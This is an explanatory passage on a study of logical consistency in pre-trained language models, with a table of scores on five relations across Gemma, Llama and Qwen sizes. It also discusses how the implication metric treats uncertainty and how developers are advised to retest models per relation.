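If consistency came with size, developers could simply wait for better models. Richardson and colleagues found in September 2026 that on some logical relations, larger models did worse. They tested models that had only been through pre-training, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, on five relations. Each item in the test asks how probable a model finds certain words at the end of short sentences:

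- **Transitivity:** if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal.
- **Implication:** if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal.
- **Negation:** exactly one of a statement and its negation is acceptable.
- **Exclusive categories:** a golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, but not both.
- **Exclusive places:** Paris is in France or Germany, but not both.

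The program first converts the probability of a word into an estimate of whether the model treats that word as an acceptable ending. This is necessary because many acceptable endings may share the probability. It then calculates how probable it is that the relation holds, and compares this with the result for a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of items on which the smallest and largest model in each family beat that baseline:

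| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

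Scores for transitivity and implication fell sharply as model size increased in all three families. Scores for negation were low throughout and hardly changed, and those for the other two relations moved in different directions.

The fall on implication is partly due to how the test treats ignorance. "If it is a dog, it is a mammal" fails only when the first part is true and the second is false, so a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies it with a probability of 0.75. Suppose a small model gives 0.3 to "dog" and 0.5 to "mammal". The rule fails with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and holds with a probability of 0.85, so the model passes. For a larger model that gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.6 to "mammal", the rule fails with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and holds with a probability of only 0.64. The larger model fails the test, although it gives a higher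 probability to both true statements.

The measure that Kassner and colleagues used for BeliefBank counts a rule only if the system accepts the rule's condition. Under that measure, with a cut-off of 0.5, the rule wouldn't apply to the small model, and the larger model would satisfy it.

The larger model's figures would still be incoherent as credences, since every dog is a mammal and "mammal" should never be less probable than "dog". Richardson and colleagues found this pattern on average. In the Gemma family, the smallest model gave the broader conclusion an average probability 0.17 higher than that of the more specific statement, while the largest gave it one 0.24 lower. But people are more likely to call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal, and a larger model may simply have learned this habit better. Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this problem by comparing each answer's probability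 with how often the model gives that answer when asked for a wrong one. Richardson and colleagues instead correct for the number of plausible endings, which may not remove a preference for one true ending over another.

They warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and results for newer models support the warning. The most coherent models in Potash's tests were recent, fine-tuned models that reasoned before answering, whereas Richardson and colleagues read single-word probabilities from models that were not fine-tuned and did not reason first. But newer models did not always do better in Andrews and Sarkar's forecasting tests. A developer who switches to a larger or newer model therefore has to repeat the tests, and should report each relation separately because an average could hide a sharp fall in one.
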